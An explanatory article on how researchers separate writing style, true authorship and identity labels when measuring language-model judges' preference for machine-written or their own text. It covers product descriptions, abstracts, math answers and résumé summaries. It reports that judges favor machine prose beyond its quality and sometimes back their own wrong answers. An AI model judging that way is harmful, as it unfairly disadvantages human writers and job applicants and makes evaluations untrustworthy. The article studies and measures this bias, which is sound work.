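# Experimental designs that separate text style, true authorship and identity labels in AI favoritism

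## The possible causes and why a simple comparison confuses them

AI favoritism is a language model's tendency to prefer machine-made text, or machine partners, over human ones by more than quality justifies. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write text and also grade answers, rank summaries and help review scientific papers. Laurito, Davis and colleagues found in *AI AI Bias* (2024) that models often choose a machine's text over a human's when they aren't told who wrote which.

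A model might make that choice because it favors a certain writing style, because it detects some trace of machine authorship, perhaps its own, or because it reacts to an author's name in the prompt. The machine's text might also just be better, in which case the choice isn't favoritism. The remedy depends on the cause, since hiding authors' names from a model doesn't remove a preference for machine prose, nor does evening out the prose remove a reaction to names.

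Much of the research concerns a narrower case, self-preference, in which a model favors its own output over that of other models or people. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) describe this as a bias when human annotators consider the texts equally good. Without a condition like this, a model that correctly ranked its own work first would count as biased.

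### What a judge receives

A judge is a language model used to score texts or choose between them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) describes the two usual formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gets one answer and returns a number. Pairwise comparison requires many judgments when there are many competitors, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. Single-answer grading requires fewer, but it can miss small differences, and its scores shift more when the judge model changes.

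Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a formal definition that covers both:

$$E \leftarrow P_{\text{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

Here *x* is the material being evaluated, *C* is its context (the wording of the prompt and any earlier conversation), the circled plus sign joins the two into one input, and *E* is the verdict that the model *P* generates from that input. The formula has no term for the author of *x*, and most of the reasoning below follows from this.

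The order of the options can also sway the result, because a judge may pick an option for where it appears in the prompt, a tendency called position bias. The standard precaution is to ask every question twice with the options swapped, so that neither author benefits from its position. Swapping makes the comparison fair, but a strong preference can still look weak, as Laurito and colleagues show with the following calculation. Suppose a judge picks whatever comes first 80% of the time, and in the other 20% of cases picks the machine text nine times out of ten. Over both orders, the machine text wins half of the first group and nine tenths of the second, or 58% overall.

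### Four differences in one comparison

A shop might have two descriptions of the same lamp, one by an employee and one by a language model, and ask a judge which is better. The descriptions differ in style, meaning wording, rhythm and formatting, all of which can change while the content stays the same. They also differ in true authorship, which is who or what actually produced the text, whether or not the prompt reveals it. They may carry different identity labels, which are statements in the prompt about who wrote a text or who a partner is. A label can be true or false, and a false label that gives a text the identity of the other source is a swapped label. A test with no identity labels is a blind condition. Finally, one description may be better because it is more accurate, more complete or more useful to someone who wants a lamp.

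If the judge picks the model's description, any of these could be the reason, alone or in combination. Research on how text affects readers generally faces this problem. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) points out that texts vary along many dimensions at once. Two product reviews, for example, may differ in sentiment, subject, specificity, writing quality and author style. To isolate the effect of one dimension, a researcher has to find or make texts that differ only in that dimension.

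Style and quality are especially hard to separate. A well-placed paragraph break is style by the definition above, since the content is the same without it, yet many readers would say it makes the text better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this mixture inevitable in generated text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) objects to the usual measure of self-preference, which subtracts the scores a judge gives other models' answers from the scores it gives its own. A model that writes better answers will get a positive number even if its judgments are perfectly fair.

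Two more terms describe how a text stands in relation to a particular judge. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model, and low perplexity means that the model finds the text predictable. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity from those probabilities. For a text of *n* tokens,

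$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where the *p* inside the sum is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm. Averaging is necessary because otherwise every long text would look surprising merely for being long. A model that predicted each token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, and one that was always torn evenly between twenty tokens would have a perplexity of 20.

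The perplexity of a text depends on which model is used to compute it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, show this with a toy language of three color words and a text that consists of "red" four times and then "blue". A model that gives each color a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text. A model that gives red a probability of 80%, and blue and green 10% each, has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text. Since a language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, its own output will tend to have low perplexity for it. A judge that favored predictable text would therefore favor its own output, even if it couldn't tell who wrote it. However, predictability is not a pure measure of style, because a passage that was in a model's training data will also have artificially low perplexity, whoever wrote it.

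Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from that of others. Researchers usually test it by showing a model two texts and asking which one it wrote, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" empirically, to mean that the same underlying model wrote the text and now evaluates it. They don't claim that the model has any idea of itself. On this reading, recognition and preference are separate, and a model can prefer its own texts without recognizing them.

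### How authorship could reach the verdict

*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant et al., 2020) describes how a text influences an outcome as a chain: a writer produces the text, a reader perceives certain properties in it, and these perceptions lead to the outcome. To apply this chain to an AI judge, we need to add only the context in the prompt. True authorship is at the start of the chain and can affect the verdict only through the later steps.

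If a person and a model both write "The battery lasts ten hours", and the prompts also match, the judge receives the same text twice, so who wrote it cannot affect the verdicts. The two verdicts might still differ because language models usually pick their output tokens partly at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from Thinking Machines, explains that commercial services can give varying answers to one prompt even with that randomness set to zero. A passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison gives the main reason, which is that the load on the servers changes from moment to moment. This noise is unrelated to authorship and cannot favor either author, but it is a reason to run each comparison several times.

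True authorship can therefore affect the judgment only through the text or the context. It might shape the text's style, content or quality, or leave a signature that the judge can recognize even where a human reader would notice nothing. In the context, authorship is usually indicated by a label, but the layout of a conversation can also imply that the judge itself wrote something. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this implied cue from an outright statement.

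The two routes need different experiments. Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Some Reflections on Drawing Causal Inference using Textual Data*, discuss a parallel case, the effect of an author's gender on the popularity of posts in an online forum. They consider it highly speculative to ask what tone, style or topic the same person would have chosen with a different gender identity. However, a researcher can change readers' perception of the author's gender by changing an icon next to the post, without changing the text. The "treatment" then happens when the reader first sees the post, after its content is already fixed.

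An identity label on a text works like that icon. The label effect is the change in score or choice when only the label changes. A researcher can measure it on a single text, so style and quality stay the same. The source effect is the difference in score or choice between texts of different true authorship when the label is held fixed. Here machine authorship is somewhat easier to study than gender, because a researcher can give the same assignment to a model instead of a person. But the model will write a different text, so the source effect always combines the effects of several differences between the texts. If some of it remains after an experimenter accounts for style and quality, the remainder is a sign of something else in the text. It could not be a response to authorship as such.

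It is hard to separate these causes by comparing existing texts statistically. A researcher could collect many human and machine texts, measure their features, and compare those that are alike in everything except the author, but a detailed enough description of a text reveals which source it came from. Neubrander and colleagues study this problem for properties that particular words encode, such as positive or negative sentiment, and prove a limit that also applies to authorship. If a classifier can sort the texts from their descriptions with an error rate of 1%, then at most 10% of them can have descriptions that leave between a 10% and a 90% chance of either source. Nearly all the rest have hardly any comparable texts from the other source. A cruder description yields more comparable texts, but the researcher can't be sure that they match in quality. This is a good reason to create texts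 and labels specifically for the experiment, as the experiments in this field mostly do.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show what each kind of comparison can recover. A judge scores texts one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. The human and machine texts are equally good. An unlabeled human text gets 5.0. Machine style adds 0.6, other traces of machine authorship add 0.1, and the label "AI" subtracts 0.4. The label "human" does not change the score.

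| Invented scores | No label | True label | Swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Machine text | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Machine text's lead | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The judge has a sizeable preference for the machine text and a sizeable aversion to the label, and the two partly cancel. Someone who ran only the test with true labels would find a lead of 0.3 and report a mild preference for machine text. If the label had reduced the lead by 0.7, the lead would have been zero and the judge would have looked neutral.

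Swapping the labels separates the label effect from the combined effect of style and other traces of authorship. With true labels, the label penalty falls on the AI text, so its lead of 0.3 equals style plus other traces minus the penalty. With swapped labels, the penalty falls on the human text, so the AI text's lead of 1.1 equals style plus other traces plus the penalty. Half the difference between the two leads is 0.4, which is the label effect. Their mean is 0.7, which is the combined effect of style and other traces and agrees with the blind condition.

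Changing the label cannot separate the effect of machine style from that of the other traces, because both stay in the text whatever the prompt says about the author. No combination of the six scores in the table can therefore divide the 0.7 between them. The researcher needs another text, a version of the human text rewritten in machine style. Without a label, this version scores 5.6. Its gain of 0.6 over the original human text is the effect of style, and the remaining 0.1 gap between it and the machine text is the effect of the other traces.

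### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The sums work out neatly because the effects in the example add up, but real effects may not. Suppose the "AI" label lowers the machine text's score by 0.4 but the human text's by only 0.2, perhaps because the label is less believable on the human text. The machine text's lead is still 0.3 with true labels but only 0.9 with swapped ones. Half the difference is now 0.3, which is the average of the two label effects but matches neither, and the mean of the leads is 0.6, although the blind lead is still 0.7. Chae and colleagues allow for this possibility in the equation they fit to their scores. It has one term for the label, one for the actual source and a third, the interaction, for how much the label's effect depends on the source. In the original invented example, the interaction is zero. Effects are also unlikely to add up near the end of a scale.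 If a judge already picks the machine text 95% of the time, a label can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points, even if it strengthens the judge's preference considerably.

A further assumption is that the word "human" has no effect. If it raised scores by 0.1, half the difference between the leads would be 0.5. That figure would combine the penalty for "AI" with the bonus for "human", and only a comparison with unlabeled texts could show the size of each.

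A difference in quality between the texts distorts the estimate of source favoritism but not the estimate of the label's effect. If the machine text were better by 0.2, its lead would be 0.5 with true labels and 1.3 with swapped ones. Half the difference between these leads, which estimates the label's effect, would still be 0.4 because the quality advantage is the same in both conditions and cancels. Their mean, which is the estimate of source favoritism, would rise to 0.9, but part of that would be a fair judgment of quality. Evidence about labels is therefore generally easier to trust than evidence about sources.

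Rewriting requires the strongest assumption, that it changes style and leaves quality alone. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) states the general requirement that a valid estimate must separate the changes a researcher intends from other variation in the text. If the rewrite also cleared up a muddled sentence worth 0.2, the human text would gain 0.8, more than the whole 0.7 lead, and the other traces would seem to count against the machine text. Another error is harder to notice. When a language model does the rewriting, it may add the other traces along with the style. The gain would then be 0.7, and the researcher would attribute the entire lead to style.

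## Blind comparisons and the problem of quality

In a blind comparison, judges can't react to names, but they may still prefer machine-written texts because those texts are better. A researcher therefore needs an independent measure of quality before calling the preference favoritism. Much of the disagreement about blind experiments concerns that measure.

### Products, abstracts and films

Laurito and colleagues published the final version of their experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They adapted a method from research on hiring discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. Their experiment varies the prose instead of the name. A judge reads two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model, and chooses which item to buy or recommend.

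The human texts were 109 product listings from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, both wrote the competing texts and acted as judges: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

The researchers tried to give the writing model the facts without the human author's wording. For products, the model worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human listing, leaving out the promotional language. For papers, the model received everything except the abstract and was asked to match the human abstract's length, because machine abstracts otherwise ran two to three times as long. For films, it received only the title and year. Machine-written film summaries therefore depended on what the model had retained from its training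 and could differ from the human summaries in content as well as style.

The researchers gave the judge each pair twice, once in each order. The judge replied in prose, and a second query extracted its choice. The researchers left replies with no clear choice out of the percentages. For GPT-3.5, this excluded 44 of 220 product trials.

As a check on quality, 13 research assistants were given the same choices as the models, without knowing who had written each text. Six raters judged each kind of item, and they could state no preference. The only machine-written texts they saw were by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference for machine-described items exceeds the raters' preference.

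| Chose the machine-described item | Human raters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, text by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products, text by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Abstracts, text by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Abstracts, text by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, text by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films, text by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

### What the human raters can settle

The models' rate is higher in five of the six rows, but the rows are not equally good evidence. A choice rate depends both on which text is better and on how consistently the chooser notices the difference. Suppose that GPT-4's abstract is better in 80% of pairs and that neither chooser is biased. A judge that always spots the better abstract will choose GPT-4's 80% of the time, while a rater who gets one pair in three wrong will choose it only 60% of the time (two thirds of the 80%, plus one third of the remaining 20%). These invented figures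 are close to the real 78% and 61%, so a gap of that size could arise without bias.

Random errors of this kind pull a rate toward 50% but cannot move it past that point. The raters chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time and the models chose them 89% of the time, so carelessness cannot explain the gap, and the two groups must have responded to different things. For GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, both groups leaned the same way, and the models may simply have chosen more consistently. The raters chose GPT-3.5's abstracts 49% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show a preference.

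Laurito and colleagues made a similar distinction in their 2024 preprint. GPT-4 chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 88% of cases, while the research assistants chose them in about 28%. The team judged this gap to be discrimination. For abstracts the corresponding rates were 77% and 60%, and the team called the result inconclusive because models might just write better abstracts than people do. They also pointed out that an abstract is a sample of how the paper itself is written, so someone choosing papers has a legitimate reason to care about its style. In the published version they treat the smaller gaps as evidence of bias too, but the preprint's more cautious reading of the table is safer.

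The preprint's human figure is low partly because the total includes abstentions, which the models were not allowed. Of 214 human choices about GPT-4's product descriptions, 59 went to the machine text, 138 to the human text and 17 to neither. Without the abstentions, the share of human choices that went to the machine text rises from 28% to 30% for products and from 60% to 65% for abstracts. This barely changes the product result, but it shrinks the gap between humans and models for abstracts by almost a third.

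Even for products, to conclude that models are biased because their choices differ from the raters', Laurito and colleagues have to assume that the raters' preferences set a plausible upper limit on what prose style can legitimately reveal about the goods. They concede in the preprint that models might be "superhuman" shoppers who notice something people miss. That seems unlikely here, since both listings describe the same product and the writing model worked from facts in the human listing. The small number of raters is a bigger weakness. Their hundreds of choices reflect the taste of only a handful of people, and Laurito and colleagues themselves call the human test preliminary.

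In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that human texts, especially amateur ones, may be less polished than machine texts, so that some of the bias would be a response to real quality, and suggested comparing machine texts with expert human writing. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that sellers often hire professionals to write listings and that academics put substantial effort into abstracts. They also argued that if machine prose is "effective" only with machine readers, that is the risk they set out to study. This answers the objection for products, where the raters liked the machine text less, but not for abstracts.

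### How position bias hides a preference

Asking in both orders pulls the measured preference toward 50%, and a short formula gives the size of the pull. Let *d* be the share of pairs in which position decides the choice, and *c* the share of the remaining pairs in which the judge picks the machine text. The measured preference *m* is then

$$m = \frac{d}{2} + (1-d)\,c$$

because the machine text wins exactly half of the choices that depend on position. With *d* at 80% and *c* at 90%, the formula gives 40% plus 18%, which is the 58% in Laurito and colleagues' example. Anyone who knows *d* can run the calculation backward to recover *c*.

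The published tables report how often each judge chose the first option, which differs slightly from *d*. A judge with no position bias chooses it 50% of the time, and the judge in the example would choose it 90% of the time. GPT-4 chose the first option in 73% of its film trials, so position decided at least 47% of them. If such a judge had a measured preference of 70%, its preference among the pairs that position did not decide would be about 88%.

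Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the experiment's public records and counted directly how often position, rather than content, decided a judge's choice. A choice was attributed to content if the judge picked the same text in both orders, and to position if it picked the same position. Across the 27 runs with usable records, position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. Some runs favored the first position and others the second. In one run, GPT-3.5 picked the second film summary nine times in ten.

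The corrected figure of 90% in the example may overstate the judge's preference across all pairs. Position probably decides the pairs in which the judge has only a weak preference, so the corrected figure describes the pairs in which its preference is strong. The correction still strengthens the product result and leaves the abstract result inconclusive, because it moves the models' rate further from 50% without changing which side it is on.

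### A judge's own text and other machine text

The preprint's subtitle was *Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content*, which could suggest that each model prefers its own writing. Because the same five models wrote and judged, the data can test this. Żatuchin arranged the results in a grid for each kind of item, with a row for each writer and a column for each judge, and fitted the equation

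$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here *y* is the rate at which judge *j* chose writer *i*'s text over the human one, *a* is how attractive a writer's text is to every judge, *b* is how much a judge favors machine text in general, *μ* is the overall average and *e* is noise. The bracket equals 1 when writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so *γ* is a judge's extra preference for its own text.

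For products, judges chose their own model's descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. The premium was −1.0 points for abstracts, 5.4 for films and 1.9 for all three together. To see whether chance could produce the combined figure, Żatuchin recalculated it for all 120 ways of matching judges to writers, treating each as the "self" pairing. Seventeen of them gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so the combined premium is not distinguishable from noise. The test would have detected a combined premium of five points 97% of the time, but it could not reliably detect one below three.

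Every judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. This looks like a shared preference for machine text, or for GPT-4's text in particular, rather than self-preference. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, discloses that the question bears on its business.

An analysis that ignored position bias could have concluded that Llama disfavors its own writing. Llama chose its own product descriptions almost 20 percentage points less often than it chose those of other models. But its choice depended on position in 72% of the pairs that included its own text and in only 26% of the others. In the pairs where its choice depended on content, it favored its own text by 2 percentage points.

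### Questions with checkable answers

Most research on quality controls concerns self-preference and compares machine-written texts with each other. One way to avoid relying on raters is to use questions with right answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), factual multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks whose solutions a computer can run (MBPP+). Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders and without names.

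The informative cases are the disputed questions, on which exactly one of the two answers is correct. Chen and colleagues calculate two rates from them:

$$\text{legitimate} = \frac{\text{judge chose its own answer, which was right}}{\text{judge chose its own answer}}$$

$$\text{harmful} = \frac{\text{judge chose its own answer, which was wrong}}{\text{judge's own answer was wrong}}$$

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B had a legitimate rate of 96.57% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both rates can be high because the first is a share of the model's votes for itself and the second is a share of its wrong answers. Suppose a judge answered 960 of 1,000 disputed questions correctly, and chose itself on 950 of those and on 34 of the 40 it got wrong. About 97% of its votes for itself would be right, but it would still have chosen 85% of its wrong answers. A strong model's self-preference can therefore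 do little damage on average even when the model is nearly useless as a check on its own errors.

Stronger models generally had higher legitimate rates, and on mathematics and factual questions they also had higher harmful rates. Writing out reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate, and models trained to reason at length had the lowest.

However, a harmful rate of 86% could arise without self-preference. A model that got a problem wrong may well repeat the mistake when judging answers, and would then approve of the same wrong answer from anyone.

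### Reference judgments

Open-ended tasks have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* replaces it with the combined verdict of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and subtracts the rate at which these reference judges prefer a model's answers from the rate at which the model itself prefers them. In its simplest form, the resulting DBG score is

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

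where *δ* is the true difference in quality between the two answers, *b* is the judge's bias toward its own, *σ* is the function that converts such a difference into a probability of winning, and the average runs over all the questions *x*.

The results for Qwen2.5 72B show why the subtraction is useful. Qwen preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama, judging the same answers, preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The reference judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers, even though the first two figures alone would suggest mild self-preference.

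The score is hard to compare across models because the same bias can change it by different amounts. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good, but only 2 points when *δ* is 3 and the judge's answer would already win 95% of the time. Weak judges can also get high scores without any self-preference. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answer 50% of the time, so if the reference judges prefer its answers only 8% of the time, it scores 42. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 against Llama 3.1 70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. *Beyond the Surface* concludes that larger models are less biased, but some of the difference could come from the smaller models' inability to judge.

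The reference judges are also imperfect. On 100 questions they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, and they gave one model an overall win rate of 66%, compared with the annotators' 63%. That three-point gap is larger than several of the scores reported for big models. Because the reference judges are language models, they may also share the general preference for machine prose that Żatuchin found. This matters less when both answers come from machines, but it would make the judges a poor standard for comparing machine answers with human ones.

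Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, use reference scores to select pairs of equally good answers. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers count as equally good if their average grades are within 0.25 points of each other. Yang and colleagues then compare how often a judge picks its own answer with a baseline from pairs that don't include its answers. To deal with random guessing, they also drop judges that identify the better answer in fewer than 80% of clear-cut cases. The matching is less exact than the threshold suggests, since the two graders differed by more than 0.25 points on about half of all answers. Żatuchin counts eight of the 20 tested models as favoring their own answers and nine as disfavoring them.

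### Votes for another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, address the possibility that judges back their own mistakes because they can't tell that they are mistakes. They take the questions a judge got wrong and run two comparisons on each. In one, the judge chooses between its own wrong answer and a better one. In the other, a wrong answer from a different model takes the place of the judge's own. The measure of self-preference is the difference between the two votes:

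$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{own wrong answer}) - P(\text{other model's wrong answer})$$

Each *P* is the probability that the judge votes for that wrong answer over the same better answer. Roytburg and colleagues average the difference over all the questions. If the judge is merely confused by the question, it should be about as likely to vote for either wrong answer, so the difference should be near zero.

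Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues, *Beyond the Surface* and Panickssery and colleagues. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 33%, but it was 5 points more likely to vote for another model's wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54%, which was 20 points higher than for another model's, but this result is based on only 20 questions. In the news-summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. On the factual questions, however, seven of the eleven judges kept a statistically significant self-preference, which reached 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

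*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reports in its body that evaluator uncertainty explains 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and that only 10.4% exceeds the control. The abstract on the conference website instead says that the 51% of earlier findings that remain significant cover 89.6% of the "self-preference probability mass", which wrongly suggests that most of the measured self-preference survived. The individual results agree with the body of the paper, and Chae and colleagues cite it in that sense. About half of the earlier findings therefore still show some self-preference, but usually much less than before.

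The preference that remains after the 89.6% reduction can still be large. On mathematics, the average reduction was almost 99%, but judges whose preference reversed, with reductions of more than 100%, offset judges that kept a sizeable one. Qwen2.5 72B's remaining 20 points imply that it backed its own wrong answers about 54% of the time and other models' about 34% of the time.

With the control, an earlier remedy also looks less effective. Chen and colleagues had found that having judges reason before voting generally improved the uncorrected rate. When Roytburg and colleagues had judges do this, self-preference fell in some cases and rose in others, notably for Qwen models.

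The other model's answer has to be a fair substitute for the judge's own, but two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the other model gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent, though less precise. Because the substitutes are also machine-written, a judge that favored all machine prose equally would show no effect on this test. A null result is therefore evidence against self-preference but not against AI favoritism in general.

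### What a blind result leaves open

Better quality controls can show that a preference is unjustified, but they may not show what caused it. A judge could choose GPT-4's product listing 89% of the time because it favors smooth prose, because it favors the details machines tend to mention, or because it detects machine authorship and rewards it. Laurito and colleagues did not test whether their judges could recognize machine text. In their reply to Yu, Kulveit and colleagues accept that the judges may have been reacting to "stylistic regularities" of AI writing, but argue that the harm to human sellers would be the same.

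The lack of an own-model premium counts against one version of the recognition account, in which each judge recognizes and rewards its own work, but judges could still be recognizing machine writing in general. A clear premium wouldn't have proved recognition either, since a model might favor its own text because it finds that text more predictable, or agree with an answer because it would have reasoned the same way. These explanations could also account for the self-preference that remains after Roytburg and colleagues' control.

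The cause might also lie in the human texts. Laurito and colleagues raise the possibility that models react against signs of the writer's class, race or nationality in some human prose, and favor machine prose because it lacks them. The apparent preference for machine prose would then be partly social prejudice. More blind choices between the same texts could not test this, because the signs and the human authorship always occur together. Researchers would have to alter the texts, as later experiments with résumés do.

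## Rewriting and editing texts so that style and author come apart

Rewriting a text lets researchers vary its style while its author and content stay the same, which a blind comparison can't do because each text exists in only one version. A model can put a person's text into its own words, a researcher can disguise a model's answer by swapping a few words, and a human editor can rework a machine draft. If a judge's choice changes with the wording while the content stays fixed, the wording at least partly explains the choice.

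Rewriting can also change a text's quality or claims and leave traces of the rewriter, so the reliability of these experiments depends on how well they check for these side effects.

### Résumés in a model's words

Many employers now screen résumés with language models, and many applicants use language models to write them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether a screening model favors applicants who used that same model to write their résumés. They took 2,245 résumés in 24 occupations from the website LiveCareer, which job seekers had written before language models were in common use.

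The experiment changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Nine models each received every résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words, roughly the range of lengths in the middle half of the human summaries. Each model then saw its own summary and the human one in random order, without the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger candidate.

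Xu and colleagues report each result as a gap, which is the probability that the judge picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. If *p* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own summary, the gap is 2*p* − 1, so a gap of 98% means that the judge chose its own summary 99% of the time. All but the smallest of the nine models, Llama 3.2 1B, had gaps between 26% and 98%.

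The two summaries describe the same person, but they don't always contain the same information. In one published example, the applicant mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same résumé lists a degree from Ohio State, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A judge that sees only these summaries and has to compare skills and experience has a good reason to pick GPT-4o's.

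To account for quality, Xu and colleagues fitted a regression to each judge's choices. For a pair of summaries, it amounts to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_1 + \beta_2\cdot\Delta\phi + \beta_3\cdot\Delta\psi$$

where *p* is now the probability that the judge picks its own summary in that pair. The term Δ*φ* stands for differences in language, such as length, long words, emotional tone and pronouns, which a word-counting program called LIWC measures. The term Δ*ψ* stands for differences in how closely each summary matches the rest of the résumé. When the summaries are alike in all these respects, both terms are zero, and *β*₁ alone gives the judge's remaining preference for its own text. For GPT-4o, *β*₁ is 2.305, which corresponds to choosing its own summary 91% of the time, or a gap of 82%. The other large models had gaps of 67% to 79%.

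These controls, such as counts of pronouns or long words, mainly measure style and only indirectly measure quality. The 82% gap is therefore a preference that the controls don't explain, and it could still reflect a difference in quality that they miss. It is also an extrapolation, because few human and machine summaries will match on every measured feature. Neubrander and colleagues identified the same problem in comparisons of existing texts.

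Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people through the survey platform Prolific to pick the better summary without knowing who wrote it. Three people worked on each comparison, and each judged 30 pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still consistently chose their own summaries in pairs where the raters preferred the human one. This is better evidence than the regression, but the raters had a different task from the models. They could open the full résumé, and they chose which summary represented it more effectively. The models couldn't see the résumé, so a list of degrees and jobs in a summary was much more useful to them than to the raters.

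### Revising the applicant's own summary

The newest version of the study adds a test closer to true rewriting, in which each model revised the applicant's own summary with instructions to improve the wording, keep every claim, add nothing new and leave the length about the same. The table shows the gaps after the regression controls. The right-hand column was converted from the published coefficients in the same way as the left.

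| Judge | New summary against human | Revised summary against human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1% | −6% |

Most of the preference remains, so the extra facts in the new summaries can't fully explain it. With a gap of 49%, GPT-4o still chose its own revision about three times out of four.

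The drop varies by model, and the published example of a revision suggests a possible reason. The applicant's summary opens with "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic". GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, the three models whose gaps shrank most, kept this opening. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek replaced it with "results-driven" and rewrote more of the remaining text. One example is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that a judge's preference grows with the amount of machine rewriting.

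The same example shows how hard it is to keep content fixed. Despite its instructions, Llama 3.2 1B credited the applicant with business growth and results beyond expectations, and omitted their experience managing personnel. Llama 3.3 70B added that clients have a "positive and productive experience". A judge looking for a strong candidate might reward small promotional claims like these.

A judge that liked every model's prose equally would produce the same gaps against human text as the self-preference named in the study's title. To tell the two apart, the judge would also have to compare the human summary with another model's. Xu and colleagues instead had three of the judges, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, compare their own summaries directly with one another's. In the revision test, GPT-4o preferred Llama's and DeepSeek's revisions to its own, by 25 and 21 percentage points.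 Llama and DeepSeek also preferred their own revisions to GPT-4o's, by 33 and 23 points, so all three judges rated GPT-4o's revisions the weakest. Llama and DeepSeek each preferred their own work to the other's by less than 10 points. The résumé experiment is therefore good evidence that models prefer machine prose in general, in line with Żatuchin's reanalysis of the product descriptions, but weak evidence that they prefer their own.

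### Shortlists and remedies

Xu and colleagues then simulated how these preferences would affect hiring. In each run, they entered five applicants twice each, once with the human summary and once with the judge's own, and the judge shortlisted four of the ten entries for interviews. A neutral judge would pick two of each kind on average. Over 30 runs in each of the 24 occupations, averaged over three judges, entries with the judge's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting, and smallest in agriculture and the automobile trade.

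The simulation gives a sense of the effect's scale but no new evidence about its causes, since it uses new summaries with all their extra facts. It also contains no entries from other models, so it can't show whether an applicant needs the employer's model or would do just as well with any other.

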